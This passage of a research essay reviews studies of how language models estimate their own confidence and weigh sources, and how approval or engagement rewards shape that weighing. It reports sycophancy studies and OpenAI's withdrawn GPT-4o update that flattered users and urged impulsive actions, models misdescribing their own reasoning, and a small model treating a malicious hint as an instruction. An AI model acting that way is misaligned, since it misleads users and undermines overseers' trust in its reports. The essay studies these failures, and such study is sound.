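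Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. The drop in admitted uncertainty from 62.3% to 9.7% fits that conclusion. But they measure belief using the trained model's output, and RLHF can distort answer probabilities. A probe on the activations would have been a more independent check.

### Whether a model can read its own states

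A model might also fail to report an estimate because the process that produces words has no access to it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong et al., 2025) describes a case from earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, partly by estimating that the sum was near 92. When asked for its method, the model listed steps it hadn't used.

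Ji-An and colleagues adapted neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They showed a model sentences, each labelled according to how strongly it activated one pattern inside the model, then asked the model to predict the label of a new sentence. Llama-3.1-8B improved with more examples and did best on a pattern related to moral judgement. It did worse on patterns without a clear meaning, and its predictions were much less accurate than the activations allowed. When asked, models could also write sentences that raised or lowered the activation of some patterns.

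None of the patterns represented confidence, and a model may not need to examine its own activations to do this. If the labels separate moral sentences from immoral ones, it can label the new sentence by judging its morality. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) raises this kind of objection to the work on control, arguing that the experiments didn't ensure that the model had privileged access to the activations. Intervening on the model can again address the problem. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes changing a model's internal belief state and checking whether its report changes too. The report did change, but the paper calls this evidence preliminary.

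### Acting on confidence

Even a model that uses its confidence may use it poorly. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions, but this raised its accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions, so if it had answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident, it would probably have got around 90% of them right.

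Explicit instructions didn't fix this. The Google DeepMind researchers told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, and their confidence affected abstention about as much as the threshold did. But GPT-4o abstained about half the time when it was 80% confident and the threshold was only 46%. Gemma rarely abstained under the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

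Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models without asking about confidence. In his Delegate Game, a model sees each question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose track record it has seen. If each would get half the questions right, independently of the other, the team would score 75% if the model passed exactly the questions it would get wrong, and 50% if it passed questions at random.

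Many of the models were more likely to pass a question to their teammate if they had got it wrong in an earlier test, even after Ackerman controlled for superficial signs of difficulty. The relationship was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Ackerman used the spread of a model's answer probabilities instead of its past correctness, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above that of the better player alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

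Some models relied on misleading cues. Several were more likely to hand over questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves, even when their teammate was stronger, and Ackerman suspects that RLHF contributed. That would be a failure to act on an estimate, since a model can have a useful estimate of its own reliability and still hand over too few questions.

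Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. He tells the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. A model that could work out what it would have said should avoid that answer. After he allowed for changes caused by rewording the prompt alone, even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Newer models generally did better in both games.

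### Changing an answer after advice

Premise 1 also requires uncertainty to determine how much new information changes a belief. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested this by asking models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then showing them advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. Inventing the adviser let the researchers decide whether it agreed with the model's choice.

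Most of the analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B. The model changed its answer more often when it was initially less confident, and it was more likely to follow an adviser with a higher stated accuracy. Both effects are in the right direction.

The size of the change was wrong. With two options, a model whose confidence is c should switch after contrary advice only if the adviser's accuracy, a, is higher than c. By Bayes' rule, its new confidence in its original answer should be

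c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

If c is 0.8 and a is 0.7, this is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. The table compares this rule with Gemma's behaviour when the prompt hid its original answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below a confidence of | Usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

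The adviser with 50% accuracy provides no information, yet Gemma usually switched to its answer when they disagreed, unless Gemma was at least 77% confident in its own. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice 1.1 times as far.

When Gemma could see its original answer, it switched after contrary advice 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer was not new evidence. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because when the researchers replaced the model's answer on an easy task with a wrong one, it corrected the answer 74.5% of the time.

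Gemma's uncertainty affected how far it revised its beliefs, but so did the direction of the advice and whether it could see its earlier answer, neither of which should have mattered in this way. GPT-4o showed the same two biases. DeepSeek 7B didn't follow the advice at all.

### A model that always says 95%

A hypothetical model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and states 95% confidence every time. Its stated confidence has an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5. A probe on the model's activations gives 60 of the answers a 90% chance of being right, and 54 of them are. It gives the other 40 a 40% chance, and 16 of them are right. The probe is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.79.

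This model does not state its confidence honestly. It is less clear whether it can estimate its chance of being right. Its activations contain the information needed for an estimate, but the MATH probe's failure on AIME suggests that the percentages may have come from the probe. It is safer to say that the model distinguishes better answers from worse ones than that it has an estimate of 90% or 40%.

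Kalai and colleagues' exam can test whether the model can act on the information. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering everything scores 70 − 90 = −20, while answering only the 60 questions with high probe scores gives 54 − 18 = 36. If the model chooses those 60 without help, it can act on what it encodes, even though its stated confidence is still 95%. If a developer uses the probe to block the other 40 answers, the whole system also scores 36, but this doesn't show that the model could have done so alone.

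The probe provides no evidence about the remaining ability, judging the reliability of sources, because it might be detecting familiar topics or easy questions. A test of that ability would have to keep the question the same and vary the source.

### Whether an implicit estimate is enough

One answer is that premise 1 requires only that uncertainty be encoded, not that it be reported. Researchers treated neural activity in Kepecs and colleagues' rats as a sign of confidence, although the rats could not state an estimate. By the same standard, activations that predict a language model's errors would count as encoded uncertainty, even if the model describes that uncertainty badly.

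The other answer is that the premise requires a system both to encode uncertainty and to use it to set how far new information revises its beliefs. Information that only a researcher's probe can read doesn't affect those revisions. The case for confidence signals in rats rests on behaviour as well as recordings, since inactivating the brain region changed what the rats did.

The stricter answer fits the wording of the premise better. Probe results alone don't show that a model meets that standard, but the experiments on abstention and advice suggest that some current models do, crudely. Their confidence affects what they do and how readily they change their answers, though often by the wrong amount. All of these models were first trained on text prediction, and none of the experiments separates its effects from those of later training. If reward in later training produced the mechanism, premise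 3 is wrong, and if text prediction or imitation produced it, premise 4 is wrong.

That applies to a model's confidence in its own answers. The advice experiment comes closest to testing how a model judges a source, but the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, so the model did not have to estimate it.

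## How language models weigh the sources they read

Unlike Gemma's invented adviser, web pages don't come with a stated accuracy, so a model has to estimate their reliability from other cues. It can use a source's label, such as the name of a newspaper, and the reputation attached to it; the source's record, meaning how its earlier claims in the same conversation turned out; or the content of the page. In the *Prison Break* case, a model might favor the first page because a well-known broadcaster published it, because the same site had just got three other premiere dates right, or because the page lists both a premiere and a finale, which would explain the other page's mistake.

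### What an ideal reader would do

An ideal reader would treat a reputation as a starting estimate and revise it as the record grows. One way is to count the reputation as imaginary past reports. Suppose a newspaper starts with nine right out of ten and an unknown blog with one right out of two. If the newspaper then makes five errors, its expected reliability falls to 9/15, or 60%. If the blog gets its next five reports right, its expected reliability rises to 6/7, or 86%, and the reader should now prefer the blog. A better-established reputation should change more slowly. If the newspaper had started with 900 right out of 1,000, the same five errors would lower its expected reliability only from 90% to 89.6%.

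A page's content matters partly because some claims are implausible no matter who makes them. Features of the writing should count only to the extent that they correlate with truth. If sensational language appears in 40% of false articles and 20% of true ones, finding it doubles the odds that an article is false. Agreement between independent sources is further evidence, but a second copy of a claim from the same source is not.

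### Source-weighting from text prediction alone

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning can lead a model to absorb more from one source than from another. The researchers trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages to predict text, without using a reward or adding a component for estimating uncertainty.

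The first stage used facts about famous people, with each name replaced by a random alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training examples were questions with answers, such as what xyz did (queen). Others were definitions that linked an alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags, which represented sources. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers in the training data, and definitions with the other tag never did. The model could therefore predict answers better by using the first kind of definition and ignoring the second.

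The second stage contained only definitions, which introduced new people and new aliases. Each tag appeared on some of them, and all of them were now correct. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the tag that was reliable in the first stage. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs with different random strings. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition almost equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions.

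The gap widened when the tag was a better guide to accuracy, and it first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. When the tag was a very good guide, the model relied more on false definitions tagged as reliable than on true ones tagged as unreliable, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions.

Some of the results are hard to explain. The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain why, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one.

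Even so, the experiment counts against premise 4, that today's systems have no source of the missing ability other than reward. Ordinary text contains similar clues, since a Wikipedia article usually helps a model predict other documents more than a post on the message board 4chan does. But the experiment concerns what a model absorbs during training, not how it weighs two pages it has just retrieved.

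### Rating news outlets

Language models contain a good deal of information about the reputations of real publishers. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, whose experts score outlets on criteria such as corrections and disclosure of ownership. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, with GPT-4o mini rating 32% of them unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. They were also more likely to rate a reliable outlet unreliable if it leaned right.

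Loru and colleagues then gave the models only web addresses, without the homepages. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect, dropped from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's dropped from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could evidently rate most outlets without reading them.

One objection based on this result is that the models reproduce reputations and don't judge reliability at all. Loru and colleagues use "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces verification. Walter Quattrociocchi, who co-wrote the study, goes further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, writing that a model cannot tell a reliable claim from an unreliable one "except by analogy to prior linguistic patterns".

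The objection is right that a model relying entirely on reputation can't assess an outlet too new to have one, and may miss a change of ownership or a careless article in a careful newspaper. But the experiment with web addresses doesn't show that models ignore a homepage when they have one. Outlets with respected names usually have well-edited pages too, so a model that uses both may judge almost as well without the page.

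People rely on reputation too. In Quattrociocchi's description of how a person assesses a doubtful headline, one step is to consider whether the outlet has a history of careful reporting. Most readers learn such histories from other people, as a model learns them from text. If the reputation began with somebody checking the outlet's claims, anyone who relies on it benefits from those checks but also takes on the checkers' biases.

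Loru and colleagues compared a group of agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 volunteers who had no expert training. Both groups chose and ranked criteria, read a homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 Italian-language outlets that both groups assessed, the volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents caught every unreliable outlet, but this is less impressive because they also rejected many others, including 77% of those that the volunteers considered reliable.

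The volunteers and the models both ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. Loru and colleagues suggest that the volunteers probably reached this ranking by deliberating and the models by word association, but the same ranking can't be evidence for both. They also cite the keywords that models gave as reasons for their ratings, but a model's account of its method can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave an incorrect description of how it had added two numbers. The harder test of premise 1, which uses an unfamiliar source whose record worsens, would give better evidence on this objection too.

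### From rating a source to using the rating

A model that can rate a source may still ignore the rating when it answers. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. Each model first answered a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. The researchers then told it that a real news site had given a certain answer and asked the question again. They set this answer to the true value multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, regardless of which of 132 sites they named. They took each site's reliability from a composite of published ratings.

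"Source discernment" is the correlation between a site's reliability and how much the model changes its answer. "Truth discernment" is the correlation between the size of that change and how much closer the claim was to the truth than the model's first answer. For both, 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The last column below gives the share of right answers that a model kept when it was shown a wrong claim.

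| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. A site's popularity had a larger effect (an overall correlation of 0.07) than its reliability (0.03), though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were generally better at favouring true claims and keeping right answers, but not at favouring reliable sites.

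Even an ideal reader wouldn't score 1 on source discernment, because a less reliable site can move the reader's answer further by making a more extreme claim. Suppose the first answer is 10. A good site that claims 12 and gets a weight of 0.8 moves the answer by 1.6, while a poor site that claims 30 and gets a weight of 0.2 moves it by 4. Ashkinaze and colleagues controlled for this by also comparing trials with the same question and the same multiplier. The more reliable site produced the larger change in only 51% or 52% of these pairs, where chance is 50%, so the weakness is not just a product of how the score is calculated.

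When the researchers asked models to rate each site's reliability before reconsidering the answer, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones, so the models had some idea of which sites were reliable. Under this prompt, the size of the change in the answer had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings but only 0.089 with the published ratings, though even that was higher than under the ordinary prompt. The models thus made errors both in estimating reliability and in applying their estimates. With two of the models, the researchers also presented the claim as text retrieved from the web, in case the models were treating it as hearsay from the user, but the results hardly changed.

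### Institutions, individuals and repetition

Source labels have a clearer effect when a model has no prior knowledge of the facts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair disagreed about one fact, such as a date of birth. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer, first without naming any source and then with the tables attributed to invented sources.

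Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All of them favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Since the sources were fictional, the models can't have been recalling what anyone had written about those sources and must have been generalising from the type of source. This goes slightly beyond reproducing the reputations of particular outlets, but it is still cruder than judging a source by its record.

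Repetition easily overturned these preferences. Schuster and colleagues paired a government table with a conflicting one from social media, then added support for the social media version in three ways.

| Added support for the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| A second user posts an identical table | 33.9 points |
| A second user's name appears above the same single table | 6.2 points |
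| The same user's table appears twice | 30.0 points |

In the first two rows, two users support the claim, so an ideal reader would respond equally to both. The last row adds no new support. Yet every model came to prefer the social media version when its table appeared twice, whether one user or two had posted it. A search tool that returns several copies of one mistaken article could mislead a model in the same way.

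These models had to choose an answer immediately, without reasoning in writing, which may make them more susceptible. Schuster and colleagues also added an option to say the question couldn't be answered. That is the right choice when the two tables are equally plausible and have no sources, but most models seldom chose it. OLMo-2 7B gave it a probability of 0.2%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%, the highest of the 13 models, and this fell to 45.8% when the tables had sources.

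### A source's track record

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt gave the percentage of earlier questions that a source had answered correctly. Models followed the source more often when the percentage was higher. They were especially likely to follow an answer that appeared to come from an official lookup tool. Most models shifted nearly as much toward the answer when a user merely reported what the tool had returned, although a user can misreport a result.

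The direction of these effects is right, but their size may not be. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured the size with two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They had each model answer four-option questions hundreds of times, with and without a hint from a predictor whose accuracy the prompt stated. They then measured how far the hint changed the log-odds of the suggested option, which is ln(p/(1 − p)) for an option chosen with probability p. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, the ideal change is

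ln(3r / (1 − r))

This is zero at r = 25%, because such a predictor is only guessing. It is 4.04 at 95% and −1.85 at 5%. An option that starts at 25% should therefore rise to 95% if the better predictor picks it and fall to 5% if the worse one does.

Between those two accuracies, the ideal change in log-odds increases by 5.89. Qwen's increased by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Both models moved towards the suggested option even when the prompt said the predictor was never right. Gemma 3 12B made a similar mistake in the earlier advice experiment, where it often followed an adviser who was no better than chance.

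The models could move away from an option. When a professor said it was not the answer, its log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models failed to infer from a predictor's poor accuracy that its suggestion was probably wrong.

Guo and colleagues also tried hints that named a source without stating its accuracy. A professor's opinion had more effect than a friend's, but a friend's had about the same effect as a dog's. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the suggested option by about 0.44 on average. That would raise an option's probability from 25% to 34%, while the dog's hint would raise it to at least 71%. In some of the written reasoning, the model treated the malicious hint as an instruction. These models have only a few billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to mislead.

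A model given a stated percentage also doesn't have to track the source's record itself. A model that saw a source's right and wrong answers one by one and adjusted its trust accordingly would be closer to the ideal reader. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues, called Epistemic Context Learning, as showing that models can base their trust in other agents on past interactions with them. It also raises the question of how far a record in one subject should extend to others. A source that has been right about everyday causes may deserve no special trust about spiritual ones, just as a site that is good on television schedules may be poor on medicine.

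### What makes a page convincing

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) examined how a passage's content affects a model's answer. They collected web pages on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and took a passage from each, leaving out the page's address, date and headings. They showed a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to answer using only those passages. A passage's win rate is how often the model's answer agreed with it across many such pairings. The models included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat.

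Relevance to the question had much more effect than style. A passage won substantially more often when the researchers just added a line at the top saying it was about the question. Adding scientific references, extra information or a confident tone mostly made no difference or lowered the win rate.

An ideal reader would ignore the added line, because it isn't evidence of whether the passage is right. The models are harder to fault for disregarding references, because a reader that can't look up a reference has little reason to count it, and misleading articles can cite studies too. Wan and colleagues compare the models with human habits, which aren't always a good guide to truth. Their questions have no agreed answers, so neither the models' judgments nor people's can be checked against them.

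An article's content can still contain clues to its reliability. *Weakly supervised veracity classification with LLM-predicted credibility signals* had a language model check articles for 19 signals related to credibility, and all 19 appeared more often in misinformation than in other articles. The model answered "unsure" less than 10% of the time, which may mean it was overconfident. A model that can find these signals on request won't necessarily use them when it answers a question.

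Models' answers to direct questions can be a poor guide to what they will do. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a passage was, the ratings had little to do with which passages the models sided with in their answers. Schuster and colleagues found closer agreement when they asked models which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one in the models' answers, but stronger. In 38, a clear preference reversed.

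Models can also check content against their own knowledge, and truth discernment measures how well they do this. GPT-5's score of 0.22 is well above most other models' scores in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study, but still low. Across all 13 models, those that started with a wrong answer and changed it moved away from the truth in 22.1% of trials and towards it in 21.3%. Most of the claims were false, so a model that believed everything would often have moved the wrong way. The models used outside information best on the kinds of question they already answered well.

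### Training models to weigh sources

Schuster and colleagues tried to remove the effect of repetition. Telling models to assess credibility and disregard repeated claims helped, but usually did not restore their original preferences. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to match the probabilities given by a frozen copy of itself. The frozen copy received each of two conflicting tables once, while the model in training received one of them twice.

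The skill carried over to types of source that were absent from training. The training examples came only from newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when the two test types conflicted. When a government table conflicted with one that had no source, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

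But the teacher supplied only the model's own earlier preferences, so the model learned to be consistent about sources without learning which ones were accurate. A government agency with a history of errors would have kept its advantage. Schuster and colleagues also cite Pan and colleagues (2024), who trained models to use information about credibility as they write. That approach addresses the failure to apply an estimate of credibility, which Ashkinaze and colleagues found to be a large part of the problem, but it would still depend on how good the estimate is.

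### The same model before and after reward

All these tests of how models weigh documents used finished models, so the results can't show which stage of training made the models so poor at it. Guo and colleagues suspected that reward training might make models follow hints too readily, but they didn't have versions of their models from before that training. Instead, they trained a small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, on 800 invented questions with four possible answers.

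The network first learned to weigh two sources correctly. A hint from an informative source raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by 1, and a hint from an uninformative source left them unchanged. Guo and colleagues then gave the network a reward of 1 whenever it chose the suggested answer, whichever source had suggested it. They also applied a penalty, with a weight of 0.6, for departing from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the network does best under this combination by raising the log-odds of every suggested answer by a further 1/0.6, or 1.67.

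Training also changed the network's answers to questions without a hint. The final effect of a hint is therefore

original effect + change with the hint − change without the hint

For instance, if the log-odds without a hint rose by 0.5, the effect of a hint from the uninformative source would become 0 + 1.67 − 0.5 = 1.17. In the experiment, the uninformative source gained substantial influence over the network's answers. The informative source still had more influence because it had more at the start.

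Training this network with a reward for agreement thus made it worse at weighing sources. Guo and colleagues caution that they haven't established that anything similar happened to the language models they tested. If a checker had rewarded only right answers, the network would have had no incentive to start following the uninformative source. With four equally likely answers, following that source would have earned a reward one time in four, the same as choosing any other answer.

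## What happens when approval or engagement is the reward

Guo and colleagues rewarded their small network for agreeing with a hint, whether or not the hint was right. Rewards based on approval or engagement are less extreme, because truth has some effect on how people react. But people also click on things that surprise them and approve of answers that flatter them.

### A ranker that knows which post is false

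Suppose a social network has to choose which of two posts to put at the top of a user's feed. Its ranker estimates how likely the user is to click on each post and how likely each post is to be true.

| Post | Click rate | Probability of truth |
|---|---|---|
| False post | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| True post | 0.05 | 0.9 |

A ranker that maximises clicks shows the false post. Its estimates of truth are good, but nothing in the score depends on them. Now suppose the developer adds truth to the score with a weight of w:

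score = click rate + w × probability of truth

The false post scores 0.08 + 0.1w and the true one 0.05 + 0.9w, so the true post ranks first only if w is above 0.03/0.8 = 0.0375. With a weight of 0.03, the false post still ranks first, with a score of 0.083 against 0.077. The weight needed rises with the false post's click rate. If that rate were 0.20 instead of 0.08, w would have to exceed 0.1875.

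This ranker can estimate reliability but doesn't act on the estimate. Premise 3 is about whether training on clicks would produce the estimate at all. It might, because knowing whether something is true sometimes helps to predict clicks. If a user ignores obvious hoaxes, recognising hoaxes helps a network predict that user's clicks. It helps just as much when a user enjoys hoaxes, but then the network will rank them at the top.

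*Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) describes a method that reorders a feed a platform has already ranked, raising its expected credibility while maintaining engagement. The method could run in a user's browser because it doesn't need the platform's own scores, but it requires an estimate of credibility from a source other than clicks.

### What engagement ranking promotes

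Clicks depend partly on where the ranking system puts a post. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 people used a simulated version of Reddit's popular feed. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of engagement by about 40%, but people's ratings of trustworthiness didn't differ significantly across the top ten. A system that treats raw clicks as a sign of quality will therefore mistake some of the effect of its own earlier rankings for quality.

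The best-known audit of a real engagement ranker, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), concerns divisiveness rather than accuracy. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

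The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt worse about those opponents after reading these tweets. They said they valued the algorithm's selection slightly more overall, but valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Angry tweets can be accurate, and Milli and colleagues didn't check whether any of the tweets were true.

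A later experiment comes closer to measuring source quality. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one. The share from political activists was higher in the algorithmic feed, at 27.3% compared with 21.5%.

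These figures describe types of source, so they don't establish that the algorithmic feed was less accurate. Some news outlets are unreliable, and some activists are careful. The effects on political division were weaker than the Twitter audit might suggest. Turning the algorithm on moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but turning it on or off didn't significantly change how they felt about the opposing party. The hostility that Milli and colleagues measured right after each tweet may not last.

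In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rated tweets about the 2024 US election by the credibility of the websites they linked to. X's published scoring formula multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5.

When a score adds up different reactions, one kind can make up for another. A tweet with a 30% chance of a like, 10% of a retweet and 1% of a reply scores 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.385. A second tweet, with chances of 10%, 2% and 2%, scores 0.34, although it is twice as likely to get a reply. Li and Gao argue that this favours low-credibility sources, because their tweets depend more on reactions that take one click. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies accounted for 33.0% of all replies, retweets and quotes on low-credibility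 tweets, and 46.4% on high-credibility ones.

On average, low-credibility tweets got about a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones, perhaps because well-known news outlets have more followers. Li and Gao claim that poor sources still get more exposure than they would under a different formula. They tested this in a simulation of X's ranker by holding back a tweet's score unless the tweet was likely to attract enough replies and quotes. This moved exposure away from low-credibility tweets. They also tried changing the formula's weights, but 74.3% of the 2,083 sets of weights moved exposure toward low-credibility tweets, and only 1.0% achieved even half the effect of the new rule.

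The new rule uses no data on a source's credibility. It relies on a rough correlation between good sources and replies, which Li and Gao treat as a sign of thought. But many replies are insults, and a falsehood that starts a long argument would easily satisfy the rule. The simulated users also can't adapt to the rule, whereas real publishers would.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

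Ranking tweets by what people say they value, instead of by their clicks, doesn't remove partisan bias. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and simulated a feed of the ten the user most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and political hostility than Twitter's feed. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

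X's Community Notes tries to correct for this. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful. In simplified form, its algorithm fits the ratings with

rating = general helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates all three quantities on the right from past ratings, so nobody has to label the volunteers by party. It then selects notes by their general helpfulness.

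Suppose 700 raters lean one way (+1) and 300 lean the other way (−1). Note A gets approval from 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, while Note B gets 60% from both. Note A would win a simple vote, 66% to 60%. The formula gives Note A a general helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.4, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Note B has a general helpfulness of 0.6 and no slant, so the formula ranks it first.

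Agreement between political opponents is better evidence than agreement between allies, because opponents are less likely to share an error. Community Notes uses this to estimate reliability from approval ratings, by predicting the ratings and discounting the part that partisanship explains. But it still measures what people find helpful, so a false note would pass if both camps believed it, and an accurate note would fail if one camp refused to accept it.

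### Assistants that agree with the user

The most studied effect of approval in language models is sycophancy, or putting agreement with users ahead of truth. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the early work. Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues, in a paper first circulated in 2023, then tested whether five assistants matched users' views, deferred to users' factual claims and copied users' mistakes on tasks with free-form answers.

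It is uncertain how much of this comes from reward training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats the early studies as some evidence that RLHF contributes, but notes that models may also have picked up the habit from their pretraining text.

Sycophancy is also hard to separate from good judgement, because a user's opinion is evidence. A user who remembers watching the *Prison Break* premiere in early April gives the assistant a reason to prefer April 4. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tries to isolate the effect of wording by measuring how far a model's agreement shifts when the same content comes with positive or negative pressure from the user. In six models, the shift grew as the user's wording became more committed. Some of that growth could be reasonable, since people who sound certain are sometimes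 better informed.

When the researchers told the models not to be sycophantic, it helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking the models to consider what they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and they still responded to genuine evidence. Since a prompt was enough to do this, the models probably already had most of what they needed to weigh the user's claim but didn't use it by default.

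In a 2026 *Nature* paper listed in *Pander Score* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire developed over four studies, measures several facets of sycophancy separately. Excitement was associated with positive impressions of the model, but obsequiousness wasn't. A reward based on user ratings might therefore discourage obsequiousness but encourage excitement that is just as uninformative.

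### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

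The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". Both versions of GPT-4o learned from reward, but the update changed the balance between approval and the other things OpenAI was rewarding. The ranking example has the same structure. A developer also can't tell from a thumbs-down whether an answer was false or merely unwelcome, which is Parris's complaint about single scores.

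OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to get good ratings. A model that had learned to win approval without being more useful would therefore have done well in the trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because the user data looked good.

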